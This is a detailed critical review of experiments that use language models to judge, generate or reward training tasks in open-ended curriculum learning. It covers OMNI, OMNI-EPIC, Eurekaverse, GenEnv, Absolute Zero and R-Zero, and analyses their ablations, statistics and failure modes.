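Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with an oracle, a perfect judge whose labels they wrote by hand. In Crafter, the oracle gives full weight to the 15 interesting tasks. In BabyAI, it gives full weight only to the four single-instruction tasks, because they considered the agents unready for anything longer. Across several measures at four points in training, only one difference between OMNI and the oracle was statistically significant. Ten runs might be too few to detect a small difference, but a large one is unlikely.

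GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now old, and newer models should do at least as well on these lists. They would have little room to do better, though, because OMNI already nearly matched the oracle.

A much simpler tool also did well in Crafter. Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with a sentence-embedding model, which turns each task's name into a list of numbers so that names with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard clustering method grouped tasks with similar numbers, and OMNI treated further tasks from the same group as boring. In runs of 30 million steps, the results with this filter and with GPT-3 did not differ significantly on any measure. The main Crafter result therefore shows that removing near-duplicates helps, but removing them did not require a model that understands what people find interesting.

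### Harder kinds of boring task

The two methods' results differed once Zhang and colleagues made the boring tasks less obvious. They joined every pair of interesting tasks into a compound, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", which added 105 boring tasks to the 90 repeats. After 30 million steps, agents had learned 6 tasks (3–6) with uniform sampling, 67 (65–69) with learning progress, 96 (93–99) with OMNI and 101 (97–105) with the oracle. OMNI did significantly worse than the oracle in some comparisons, but it beat the embedding filter in all of them.

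Zhang and colleagues suggest that the embedding filter fails because it compares only wording. It may treat "collect wood and stone" as new because it is longer than "collect wood", and "collect coal" as familiar because it has nearly the same form. For an agent that can already collect wood and stone, coal is the better choice. This is the strongest evidence in the Crafter experiments that a language model adds something beyond measuring text similarity, particularly since none of the three examples in the original Crafter prompt contains a compound task.

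Adding synonyms caused more trouble. Each task, including the repeats, came in six wordings, such as "collect wood", "gather wood" and "harvest wood", which made 90 interesting tasks and 540 boring ones. GPT-3 rejected the synonyms as repetition. The agent, however, had no knowledge of English and received each task as a bare set of words. "Gather" was a new symbol to it, so it could not infer what "gather wood" meant from being able to "collect wood".

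| Method | All tasks learned, of 630 | Interesting tasks learned, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 80 (77–82) | 20 (19–21) |
| Learning progress | 302 (287–306) | 53 (52–54) |
| OMNI, original prompt | 307 (296–318) | 66 (66–66) |
| OMNI, revised prompt | 393 (376–397) | 66 (66–67) |
| Oracle | 389 (380–393) | 66 (66–67) |

With the original prompt, OMNI still learned more of the interesting tasks than learning progress alone, but it had almost no advantage across the whole list of tasks. Zhang and colleagues then added a note to the prompt that the agent did not know the language and saw synonyms as completely different tasks. GPT-3 began to accept the synonyms, and OMNI caught up with the oracle.

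This failure is a small example of the objection that Herrmann and Schmidhuber later raised, that a learner may gain from things a person would not. GPT-3's answer was sensible for a student who speaks English. The problem was easy to correct once found, but the researchers found it by comparing OMNI with an oracle, and a pipeline with an endless supply of tasks would not have one. In a preliminary trial, Zhang and colleagues also gave models the agent's success rates on the synonyms, and the models changed their labels without the note.

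In one more variant, with Crafter's survival elements restored, OMNI again performed best. The paper reports p-values below 0.05, but each method had only three runs. With samples that small, the exact two-sided form of the test cannot give a p-value below 0.1, so this result is only suggestive.

### A kitchen with no fixed list

In a further experiment, the language model also wrote the tasks. The agent worked in a simulated kitchen in AI2-THOR, a realistic 3D simulator, with objects such as a fridge, a potato and a coffee machine. The agent had 13 actions, including moving forward, picking things up and slicing them.

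GPT-4 received a description of the kitchen, the tasks the agent did well and the tasks it had tried but could not yet do. The prompt contained no worked examples. GPT-4 had to propose three new tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard and were "sufficiently different" from what the agent could already do. It explained its reasoning, described the tasks in words, and then wrote code for each one as a series of object states for the agent to bring about in order. Learning progress determined how often the agent practised each task on the growing list.

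In one published example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not pick anything up. GPT-4 proposed slicing the potato with the knife, picking up the knife, and finding the coffee machine. Its code for the first task requires the potato to be visible, then the knife to be visible, and then the potato to be sliced, but it never requires the agent to hold the knife. The fault may be harmless in this simulator, but the written description and the code specify different tasks.

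After a million steps, agents trained with OMNI had learned 13 tasks (11–17), counting a task as learned if they succeeded at it more than 60% of the time. Agents that practised random tasks learned 0 (0–2), and using learning progress over a growing list of random tasks raised this to 2 (0–3). Each method had ten runs.

The random tasks were a weak baseline. A program built each one from a sequence of up to ten arbitrary object states, excluding states that an object could never reach. Most were too hard. GPT-4 also translated them into instructions for the agent, sometimes incorrectly. In the published example, the code requires a knife in the pot, but the instruction reads "put a spatula in the pot and a knife in the microwave", so the agent would be rewarded for something other than what it was told to do.

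Zhang and colleagues could not test the agents on every possible task, so they tested each method on tasks that method had sampled. OMNI's agents faced tasks that GPT-4 had chosen to suit them, and code written by GPT-4 checked whether they had succeeded. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 proposes tasks an agent can learn far more often than chance, but weak evidence that those tasks are interesting, because a generator of easy, dull tasks might have scored just as well.

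### Repeating the Crafter experiment

Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024) repeated the Crafter experiment while building *Syllabus*, a software library of curriculum methods. They put their own versions of learning progress and OMNI into the original training code and obtained matching success rates. This makes a programming error in the original curriculum code unlikely. It may be a weaker check on the judge, because Zhang and colleagues published GPT-3's saved judgements with their code, and the replication could have reused them.

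Sullivan and colleagues then tried the p(1 − p) score on the same mixture of tasks. It did significantly better than learning progress, without any language model. They expected OMNI's filter to improve it further, but it didn't, whether they sampled tasks in proportion to the score or only from the highest-scoring ones.

One possible reason is that p(1 − p) already avoids many of the repeats. An agent that collects one piece of wood 95% of the time can usually collect two, so both tasks score close to zero. The repeats that still score highly, such as nine pieces of iron, may be hard enough to be worth practising even though OMNI's designers called them boring. Sullivan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their result does show that how much the judge helps in Crafter depends on the rule it is combined with. The judge helps a great deal when added to learning progress, but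 learning progress was not the best rule available.

They also tried several curriculum methods in three other games but had to leave OMNI out because the tasks were numbered levels or maps, and a language model cannot judge from a number whether a level is interesting.

### Impossible tasks that look possible

Crafter's impossible tasks never tested the language model. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic impossible tasks. In its text game, Little-Zoo, an agent uses objects to grow plants and animals. Each goal combines an instruction with the set of objects present, and 80% of the goals are impossible because something is missing. For example, "Grow lion" is impossible without water, because the food chain starts with plants, which need water. Achievable goals that involve growing a carnivore make up only 0.1% of the list.

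Gaven and colleagues trained a small language model on the agent's recent successes and failures to predict the agent's chance of reaching a goal from the goal's text. They used the size of the change in that prediction over time as the goal's learning progress, rather than asking a model whether the goal looked feasible or interesting.

The model applies what it learns from one goal to similar goals, so the agent does not have to fail at every impossible goal separately. With 25,000 goals and 500,000 attempts, this was the only method without expert help to reach 90% success in every category. A version that used expert-defined groups, with all the impossible goals in their own group, learned faster.

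The method worked poorly when Gaven and colleagues froze the language model's weights, so the model's prior knowledge was not enough. But the model had only 248 million parameters, and a much larger one might have already learned in pretraining that a lion needs prey. Little-Zoo also had no deliberately added repeat tasks, so the experiment tests judgements about whether tasks are learnable, not whether they are interesting.

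### Letting the judge watch

OMNI's judge in Crafter received only task names, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that a model able to see the agent might detect when it was close to succeeding. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (VIP) tested this idea in 2026 with battles from the game StarCraft II. After each stage of training, a video-language model with 7 billion parameters used a recording of one battle, the win rate and a list of its earlier choices to choose the next battle. In one case the team was winning 0% of its battles, so learning progress based on wins would have been zero, but it had only one enemy left when it lost. The model kept the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

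Each finished team then trained on three new battles, with five runs per method. Teams whose judge had seen video won 53%, 84% and 76% of the time on the three battles. Teams whose judge was the same model given only text won 51%, 0% and 21%, and teams trained on randomly chosen tasks won 49%, 0% and 59%. The text-only judge was no better than random choice, in contrast to OMNI's results in Crafter. The reason may be the small model or the task names, since a code such as "3s_vs_4z" conveys much less than "collect wood". The experiment had no planted bad tasks or oracle, so the win rates show that the video-guided choices worked as a sequence, but not how many of them were good.

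## Experiments that take the judge away

Planted tasks show whether a model recognises faults that a researcher thought of in advance. Running the same pipeline with and without a judge shows what the judge contributes when the tasks come from a real generator. Faldor and colleagues made this comparison with OMNI-EPIC (ICLR 2025). Zhang and colleagues had mostly used OMNI to choose from fixed lists, whereas OMNI-EPIC writes each environment from scratch. With its judging steps in place, OMNI-EPIC produced more varied tasks and its agents solved more of them. But the main control experiment removed two judging steps together, so it can't show how much either contributed.

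### From archive to trained agent

OMNI-EPIC's archive starts with three seed tasks: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal. It has no size limit, and it stores each task's description and code. Every new task goes through the same steps:

1. OMNI-EPIC picks an archived task at random and retrieves the five learned and five failed tasks most similar to it. It measures similarity by comparing text embeddings of each task's description and code.
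2. Claude 3 Opus, acting as the task generator, reads the retrieved tasks and describes a new one.
3. The same model writes the code for the environment, including the reward function and the success check. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message and repairs the code, up to five times. If it still crashes, OMNI-EPIC drops the task.
4. GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar tasks in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. If the answer is no, OMNI-EPIC discards the task.
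5. If the answer is yes, an agent trains on the task for two million steps. It starts from the policy that learned the most similar earlier task.
6. The success check determines whether the agent accomplished the task. If it did, the task enters the archive as learned.
7. If it didn't, GPT-4o revises the environment once and the agent tries again. A task that still fails enters the archive as failed.

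In one published run, tasks built on each other. The robot first learned to cross a bridge whose segments move up and down. The generator then combined this task with the seed bridge to propose a bridge with both gaps and moving segments. Training continued from the policy for the moving bridge, and the robot learned the new task too.

Step 2 already involves a judgement, because the generator's prompt requires a task that is both learnable and interesting. Faldor and colleagues give two reasons for adding a second judge in step 4. The generator can read only a small part of a growing archive, and evaluating an idea is often easier for models than producing a good one. They compare this to a scientist who gets an idea from a few papers and then checks the wider literature before publishing. The second judge also reads only ten tasks, but they are the new task's nearest neighbours, so they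 are likely to include a near-copy that the generator never saw.

OMNI uses a learning-progress formula to choose tasks. OMNI-EPIC has no such formula, so its generator has to infer from examples of learned and failed tasks what the robot could learn next.

### The second judge's prompt

The prompt in step 4 tells GPT-4o that a task can count as interesting if "one of the following is true". It lists five grounds:

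- The task is novel compared with the old ones.
- It is creative or surprising.
- It is "fun or engaging to watch".
- It is not too easy for the robot, given its current skills.
- It is useful by human standards.

A rejection therefore requires GPT-4o to find that a task fails on all five. Suppose that it wrongly credits a dull task with each quality one time in five, and that these errors are independent. The dull task would then pass with probability

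1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The errors are unlikely to be independent in practice, but the rule still makes acceptance easy.

Each of the four faulty tasks described at the start could pass on at least one ground. The 31-metre bridge ought to fail on novelty, but it could pass as a step towards harder challenges. The task that starts the robot inside the green zone is too easy, but it could pass as novel. The door whose lever is out of reach could pass as creative, and it certainly isn't too easy. The box task could pass on any ground, because none of the five concerns whether the reward matches the description. GPT-4o receives the code and might notice such faults anyway, but the prompt gives it no reason to reject a task for them.

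The fourth ground is also hard to apply. The prompt template lists all the old tasks together, without separating the learned ones from the failed ones, so GPT-4o has little basis for estimating the robot's current skills. None of the grounds for rejection covers tasks that are too hard.

Other prompts in the pipeline cover some of these points. The task generator's instructions call for tasks that are possible in the simulator, and the code-writing instructions require the code to match the task description. No later step directly checks either requirement, so an unsolvable task can use up two rounds of training before it enters the archive as a failure.

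### Two hundred tasks without training

Training takes about an hour per task, so Faldor and colleagues did no training in their longest run. They assumed that the robot would learn every task and ran 200 iterations, not counting tasks whose code never ran.

The tasks became very different from the seeds. None of the seeds has moving obstacles or machinery, but the run produced moving platforms, buttons, levers and a dodgeball arena with automatic ball launchers. Faldor and colleagues describe clusters of related tasks, such as kicking balls, delivering objects and crossing difficult terrain. One cluster has retrieval tasks set outdoors, in connected rooms or on two levels joined by a ramp.

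They regard the differences within this cluster as interesting variations. Moving a search from a field to a building may well require new skills. But they also count differences in the number of objects and in the time limit, which is three minutes in one task and five in another. These are closer to the extra metre of bridge, and in Crafter, Zhang and colleagues had classed tasks as boring if they only required more of the same item.

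The assumption of success also affects the results. The robot can push things but cannot pick them up, yet the run includes tasks such as sorting debris into bins and clearing dishes from restaurant tables. If the robot had been trained on such tasks, it would probably have failed, and the generator would have received them as examples of failure. Without training, the generator received no evidence that the tasks were too hard. The run shows that the models can keep inventing varied tasks for 200 iterations, but not that an agent could learn them.

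### Runs with a trained robot

Faldor and colleagues also made five shorter runs with real training. In the run they feature, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the second judge rejected one task as uninteresting.

The authors point to signs that the generator adapted to the robot. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. After the robot failed on an obstacle course, the generator proposed a similar course with fewer obstacles. These examples are consistent with the generator using the record of failures, but the authors selected them from a single run.

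In the featured run, the robot learned 16 of the 22 tasks it trained on, or 73%. The median success rate across five runs was 63.2%, so the featured run was probably one of the better ones. These rates depend on the code that checks success, and people in a user study agreed with its results only 72.7% of the time.

The filter rejected only one of 23 tasks, so it can't have changed the run much directly. The generator may have rarely proposed dull tasks, or the filter may have let most of them through. We can't tell which from the count alone.

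### Removing both judging steps

The main experiment compares OMNI-EPIC with two controls. One has no archive. The other, called "Learning Progress Only", keeps the archive and the request for learnable tasks but removes interestingness from the pipeline. Despite its name, this control doesn't calculate learning progress.

Faldor and colleagues removed interestingness by deleting the request for interesting tasks from the generator's prompt and skipping GPT-4o's filter. Any difference could come from either change or from the combination. Separating them would take two more controls, one with only the wording and one with only the filter. The filter rejected only one task in the featured run, which suggests that the wording had most of the effect, at least in short runs. The filter may matter more in long runs, where a larger archive gives the generator more chances to repeat a task it hasn't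 been shown.

The first outcome measure is the variety of tasks. Faldor and colleagues embedded each task's description and code, then reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They divided the resulting plane into a 50 × 50 grid and counted the cells that contained at least one task. OMNI-EPIC filled more cells than either control, both on this grid and on coarser ones.

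This comparison used three runs per method, all with assumed success. The paper reports p < 0.05 from a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group's results tend to rank above another's. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every OMNI-EPIC run beat every control run, the exact p-value would be 0.05 for a one-sided test and 0.1 for a two-sided test. An approximation meant for larger samples gives 0.0495, which may explain the reported figure. The difference could still be real, but three runs per method are weak evidence for it.

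It is also unclear what the grid measures. Two tasks can land in different cells because their descriptions or code look different, even if they teach the robot the same skill. An embedding-based filter had made this kind of mistake in Crafter, when it treated longer task names as new. A prompt that asks for creative tasks is likely to produce more varied text whether or not the tasks teach more varied skills. The filter may also raise coverage almost automatically, because it compares each task with its nearest neighbours using the same embedding model that was used to build the grid.

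The temperature setting may also have handicapped the control without an archive. The paper lists a temperature of 0 for its language models, which makes a model choose its most likely output nearly every time. If the control used this setting and its prompt never changed, it would have kept proposing almost the same task. Its low coverage would then show that the generator needs changing input, but not that it needs a record of what the robot has learned.

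In the runs with real training, the methods ranked similarly on coverage, but some of the differences weren't statistically significant. Faldor and colleagues attribute this to the shorter runs, which is plausible, since a run of about 25 tasks can't fill many cells. The strongest evidence for greater variety therefore comes from the runs without robot training.

### Counting solved tasks

The second outcome measure counts tasks that agents learned. It builds on ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, which researchers introduced in 2020 for a successor to POET. ANNECS counts a task if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the agent and the system eventually solves it. Faldor and colleagues' version, ANNECS-OMNI, also requires a foundation model to judge the task interesting compared with those already solved.

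Each method had five runs with real training, and OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher than both controls. Five runs per method are enough to show this, because when every run of one method outscores every run of another, the exact two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. OMNI-EPIC's score also kept rising until the runs ended. Faldor and colleagues describe this as continuous innovation without stagnation for as long as their resources allowed, which was about 25 tasks.

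The third condition makes the measure partly circular. OMNI-EPIC prompts for interesting tasks and filters them with a language model, then scores higher when a language model judges them interesting. Its ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI scores were identical, which Faldor and colleagues take to mean that all the tasks it learned were interesting. It could equally mean that tasks that had passed one such judge easily passed another. Since the condition did not lower OMNI-EPIC's score, it could only lower the controls' scores and widen the gap.

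However, OMNI-EPIC also beat the controls significantly on plain ANNECS, which doesn't involve judging whether tasks are interesting. This is the paper's best evidence that the judging steps help. It is also a little surprising, because one might expect a generator asked only for learnable tasks to produce at least as many solvable ones. A possible explanation is that the control produced more repeats, which were too easy to count towards the score. ANNECS would then be detecting redundancy from the agent's results rather than from a model's judgment.

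Both measures use only tasks that each system generated for itself. OMNI-EPIC trains a separate specialist for each task, and Faldor and colleagues offer no evidence that its agents generalise. These results don't show whether an agent trained on OMNI-EPIC's tasks would do better on an independent test than one trained on the control's tasks.

### Changing the generator's information

Four smaller experiments test other parts of the system.

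| Change | Result | Full system | Runs of the changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning-progress wording in the prompt | 0 tasks learned | 16 tasks learned | 1 |
| No failed examples | 7 tasks learned | 16 tasks learned | 1 |
| Examples drawn uniformly from the archive | 5 tasks learned | 16 tasks learned | 1 |
| Each task trained from scratch | 36.8% success (31.6–53.7) | 63.2% success (42.1–69.5) | 5 |

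The first three comparisons use the featured run as their baseline, which exaggerates the differences if that run was unusually good. At the bottom of the full system's confidence interval, 42.1%, the robot would have learned about 9 of 22 tasks. Seven learned tasks isn't far below that, so luck might explain much of the result without failed examples, but a result of zero learned tasks is much harder to explain that way.

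But the experiment with zero learned tasks changed more of the prompt than its label indicates. The original prompt requires a task that is not too difficult and can be completed in the simulator, and it treats fun as optional. The replacement drops those two requirements and says the task should be fun or engaging. It also tells the model to "design rich environments with a large number of diverse objects and terrains", which alone could make tasks harder to learn. The experiment shows that a generator asked for fun tasks in rich environments can produce only tasks the robot fails to learn, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the two requirements. A cleaner test would have deleted only those requirements.

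This version still complements the main control, which lost variety without a request for interesting tasks. With a prompt for interesting tasks regardless of difficulty, the agent learned nothing. Both results are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' original argument that a selector must consider both interest and difficulty.

Without failed examples, the generator proposed tasks similar to ones the robot had already failed. Faldor and colleagues say that those failures came from unsuitable reward functions or badly configured environments. The record of failures therefore helps the generator avoid tasks broken by its own code, as well as tasks that are too hard. But the generator may also abandon a good idea after one bad implementation. For instance, if the box-pushing task failed because of a fault in its code, the robot missed a kind of practice it might have been ready for.

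Drawing examples uniformly gave the generator a less related set of tasks to build on. It may also have hurt training, because each new task starts from the policy for its nearest learned neighbour, and that policy is less likely to help if the new task is far from everything in the archive. Similar examples would then be valuable even if they didn't improve the generator's judgement of difficulty.

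The comparison with training from scratch is the best replicated of the four, but it tests the reuse of policies more than the choice of tasks. Both versions trained on the same generated tasks for two million steps each, but the full system's agents also carried over training from earlier tasks, so they had more practice in total. The confidence intervals also overlap. The result supports the claim that earlier tasks prepare the robot for later ones, though extra training of almost any relevant kind might have helped.

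Faldor and colleagues also found that the share of tasks learned fell as the runs went on, while the gap between the full system and training from scratch widened. They conclude that the tasks were getting harder. The widening gap supports this, because prior skills should matter more on harder tasks. But the generator also has more chances to make mistakes in more complicated environments, and a rising share of broken tasks would also lower the share learned.

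### Rejected proposals that come back

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the generator and the filter could get stuck, with the generator alternating between a few types of task and the filter rejecting each one as too similar to something in the archive. They consider this unlikely because generation is random and the possible environments are so diverse. They expect the risk to shrink as models become able to read more of the archive at once.

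OMNI-EPIC could get stuck because it discards rejected tasks, so the generator gets no information about what the filter has rejected. At temperature 0, most of the randomness comes from the choice of the archived task in step 1. An archive of 25 tasks can therefore lead to at most 25 different sets of examples until a new task enters it. If every set led to proposals that the filter rejects, the system could progress only through whatever small variation remains in the models' output.

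The featured run had a single rejection and shows no sign of such a cycle. A stricter filter would be the natural remedy for a prompt that accepts tasks too easily, but it would increase the risk. Keeping rejected proposals and showing them to the generator would make repeats less likely, though it would lengthen the prompt.

### Removing one filter at a time

Later systems provide the kind of test that OMNI-EPIC lacks. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes AC/DC, which develops a population of language models alongside a growing set of question-and-answer tasks. It creates new models by merging the weights of existing ones and uses the tasks to choose which models to keep. A language model decides whether each proposed task is new enough by comparing it with the three most similar tasks in the archive. In separate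 steps, the generator tries to solve its own task, and the system removes tasks that none of the models can solve.

Dai and colleagues removed only the novelty filter from AC/DC. They measured the share of questions in outside benchmarks that at least one model in a selected group answered correctly. The full system reached 60.8% with three models and 69.0% with eight. Removing a single component, such as the novelty filter, lowered these figures by 0.4 to 1.2 points.

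This is better evidence for a novelty filter than OMNI-EPIC's controls provide, because the experiment changes only one thing and the benchmarks don't depend on the judge's opinion. But the effect is small. Removing all the evolutionary components together lowered the eight-model group's score by 7.0 points. AC/DC uses its tasks to select merged models, not to train an agent by reinforcement learning, so the effect may differ in size for a robot that has to practise each task.

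Checking that tasks are valid seems to matter more in *GRADUS* (2026), a pipeline that generates training tasks for language-model agents that use tools. *GRADUS* reports that the trained agent performs substantially worse when verification is removed. In one of its two test domains, success rose from 0.65 with no validity checks to 0.75 with the full set, which includes redesigning failed tasks using simulation feedback. The unverified curriculum was still useful because some difficult tasks happened to have solutions that worked on the first attempt. The prompt for OMNI-EPIC's second judge leaves out validity. The two systems differ too much to compare effect sizes directly, but the result suggests that judging tasks only on how interesting they are misses a property that benefits agents.

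Another way to test a judge is to replace it with a simple rule. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) compares a language model that selects practice tasks with a rule that skips a task for one round after three successes in a row, and for three rounds after three failures in a row. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the rule scored 48.6% and 30.2% on two sets of test tasks, while the language model scored 46.9% and 27.7%. These differences are close to the variation between evaluations.

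On tasks involving the code-hosting site GitLab, the language model did better than the counting rule, scoring 84.2% against 81.8%. *GEPA-Curator* attributes this to unreliable grading by another language model. Under a counting rule, a task whose grades change at random looks hard but learnable. A model that reads what the agent did, along with the grader's evidence, can detect that the grade is wrong. The explanation is convincing, but the 2.4-point advantage is smaller than the language-model version's standard deviation of 2.9.

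Faldor and Cully, who co-wrote OMNI-EPIC, later worked on *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, which has no interestingness filter. A language model still invents the levels, but the system checks only that their code runs and uses the agent's measured success rates to decide which levels to build on and replay.

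## Experiments that steer by the agent's own results

Eurekaverse, a 2024 robot parkour system, divides the work much as *Dreaming in Code* does. GPT-4o writes obstacle courses, a simulated robot trains on them, and the robot's results determine whether the next courses should be harder or easier. No model judges whether a course is interesting or learnable.

### One round of Eurekaverse

GPT-4o writes each course as a Python function. The function takes a difficulty between 0 and 1 and returns the height of the ground at every point of a 12-by-4-metre area, along with eight goals for the robot to reach in order. Liang and colleagues use the same reward function for every course instead of having GPT-4o write one. It rewards the robot mainly for moving towards the next goal at the right speed. A generated course therefore can't introduce a faulty reward function, but badly placed goals could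 still let the robot avoid the obstacles.

Before training, the system checks that the code runs, that no point is higher than 3 metres, and that the height difference between goals is less than 0.8 metres, twice the robot's standing height. Over half of the courses pass. Those that fail usually have heights in the wrong units, positions outside the grid or calls to functions that don't exist. The height limits don't restrict the width of gaps, so a course with an uncrossable gap can pass. Flat ground can pass too. Only the robot's results can reveal these two faults.

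Each round trains eight policies in parallel for 2,000 steps, each on its own set of courses. The system then tests all eight on every course from every round so far. Most of the next round's policies start as copies of the winner, and the rest as copies of the runner-up. GPT-4o rewrites the winner's courses into eight new sets, one for each new policy. Liang and colleagues argue that training several policies limits the damage from bad courses, because a policy that trained on too many of them is unlikely to win.

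The sample course in GPT-4o's prompt illustrates a round. It has six platforms in a row above a pit one metre deep. The gaps are 10 centimetres wide at the lowest difficulty and 80 centimetres wide at the highest, where the platforms are 20 to 30 centimetres high. One goal is on flat ground before the pit, one is on each platform, and the last is on the far side. The course easily passes both height checks.

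Suppose the winning policy reaches seven of the eight goals on average, or 87.5%. GPT-4o receives this figure, the separate parts of the reward, the number of times the robot stepped too close to an edge, and one-line descriptions of earlier courses. Its instructions are to write a harder course if the robot reached over 80% of the goals, an easier one if it reached under 20%, and otherwise one of the same difficulty with different obstacles. In this case, the new course has to be harder. A sample revision in the prompt replaces five of the platforms with ramps that tilt alternately left and right, so the robot has to land on a slope. It also narrows the widest gaps to 60 centimetres, so the robot doesn't have to jump as far.

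If the robot then falls into the pit every time, it still reaches the goal on flat ground, which is one goal in eight, or 12.5%. GPT-4o therefore has to make the course easier again, but it isn't told whether the slope, the gap or a coding mistake caused the failure.

### What the robot learned

Liang and colleagues tested the final policies on 20 simulated courses that GPT-4o never saw, each at ten difficulties. After five rounds, the Eurekaverse policy reached nearly two more goals on average than a policy trained on human-designed courses from an earlier parkour study. The Eurekaverse policy came close to an oracle policy trained on the test courses. A policy trained on randomly placed ramps and boxes didn't improve, even though a well-trained robot could have crossed them. They ran each method three times.

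The results carried over to a real robot about 65 centimetres long. It jumped gaps of up to 75 centimetres, climbed boxes over 50 centimetres high, walked up a 30-degree ramp and climbed a whole staircase. The policy trained on human-designed courses generally did worse on these four obstacles. On the ramp it damaged the robot, so the researchers stopped those trials.

This outcome is more independent than the task counts in OMNI-EPIC, because people designed the test and no language model scored it. But it doesn't isolate the effect of how Eurekaverse chooses courses. Eurekaverse trains eight policies per round and keeps the best, so producing a policy with 10,000 steps of parkour training takes 80,000 steps in total. Some of the policy's advantage could come from choosing among policies.

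The ablations show more about the courses:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o always makes the courses harder and never sees the robot's results | Keeps pace at first, then gets worse |
| Training only on the first round's courses | Worse than the full system |
| Training only on the last round's courses | Worse than the full system |
| GPT-4o sees its earlier courses and aims only for variety | Worse than the full system |

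The poor result with the last round's courses suggests that order matters, since a beginner can't learn from courses designed for an expert. Variety alone wasn't enough either. The version without results comes closest to testing whether measurement helps, but it replaces the three-way rule with a fixed demand for harder courses. A more informative control would have let GPT-4o guess from the course alone whether the robot needed something harder or easier. Without it, the experiment shows that using measured results works better than always making the courses harder, but not that it works better than relying on a model's opinion.

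An earlier version of Eurekaverse had an extra selection step that brought back old courses in proportion to the robot's learning progress on them, which raised the number of goals reached. Liang and colleagues then adjusted how robots move between difficulty levels within a course. A robot moves up after reaching 80% of the goals and down after reaching fewer than 40%. With these settings the extra step no longer helped, so they removed it. Similarly, OMNI's judge added nothing in Crafter once a better sampling rule was in place.

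### Paying a generator for difficulty

GPT-4o receives the robot's results in its prompt, but its weights never change. More recent systems also train the generator, by rewarding it for tasks of suitable difficulty. The agent in these systems is also a language model, usually called the solver.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, train a generator of tool-use and planning tasks. If the solver succeeds at a share p̂ of a batch of similar tasks, the generator's reward is

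R = exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²)

where β controls how quickly the reward drops away from one half. The generator learns only from batches with success rates between 40% and 60%. Because p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)², this reward ranks tasks in the same order as the variance score. Guo and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the expected squared size of a training update is roughly proportional to p(1 − p). A large update is not necessarily a useful one, however.

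The solver's success rate on generated tasks started at 13.8% and settled between about 40% and 60%. The trained generator also produced a solver 12.3% better than one trained with a generator that kept writing new tasks but wasn't trained on the solver's results. Only the generator's training differed, so this is good evidence that aiming for a particular difficulty helps. The evidence that tasks became more demanding is weaker because it is based on the length of the solver's answers, which grew from 137 to 204 tokens, and a task can require a longer answer without teaching more.

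The best target may not be one half. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use one model both to write and to solve small programming puzzles. The reward for writing a puzzle is

r = 1 − p̂ if 0 < p̂ < 1, and 0 otherwise

so the best-paid puzzles are those the solver rarely gets right. A puzzle that is too hard may get no correct answers and earn nothing, which pushes the target back up. With eight attempts and a true success rate of p, the expected reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸, which peaks at p ≈ 0.26. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, changed Absolute Zero's reward to one that peaks at one half, and validation accuracy fell by 2%. They tested only this system, with small models, but the result gives no support to one half as a universal target.

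The reward for difficulty also contributed less in Absolute Zero than in GenEnv. *CompassPlay* (2026) compares Absolute Zero with a version that rewards only solving. The full system scored 56.9% on coding tests, against 55.0% for the solving-only version, and 47.7% on mathematics tests, against 48.0%. The solving-only version was run just once, so these differences are uncertain.

*CompassPlay* attributes part of the problem to tasks that are equally hard but exercise different skills. Its reward favours tasks that would change the solver's weights in the same direction as training on a reference set of 32 mathematics problems. Compared with Absolute Zero's reward, this raised scores by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics. The gain may have been larger in mathematics because the reference problems were all from that subject.

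### When the solver marks its own answers

Absolute Zero runs each program to find the correct answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, dispense with any such check. They start with two copies of one model, a generator that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers each question ten times. The solver's most common answer counts as correct. If p̂ is the share of answers that agree with it, the generator earns

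r = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. The solver then trains on questions for which three to seven of its ten answers agreed with the most common one.

Here p̂ measures how often the solver's answers agree, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a question leaves out a condition, and the solver gives each of two answers half the time. The vote then falls between five–five and seven–three 89% of the time (912/1,024), which lets the question through the filter. Training rewards whichever answer happened to win the vote. Even an impossible question gets a p̂ above zero, since some answer is always the most common.

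R-Zero still worked at first. Three rounds raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.9, compared with 45.0 when the generator was untrained. But the model's training material got steadily worse. Huang and colleagues had other models check the majority answers. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later used GPT-5.6-Sol to check whether the questions were valid.

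| Share of R-Zero's material that passed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers correct, according to GPT-4o | 79% | 69% | 63% | – | – |
| Majority answers correct, according to Gemini | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% | – |
| Questions valid, according to GPT-5.6-Sol | 76.5% | – | – | – | 39.5% |

The two sets of answer checks differ by 8 to 14 points, so the exact levels are uncertain, but both show a steep fall. The solver's test scores peaked in round three and then dropped. In Li and colleagues' longer run, they fell to 34.6 by round ten, well below the model's score of 46.2 before any training.

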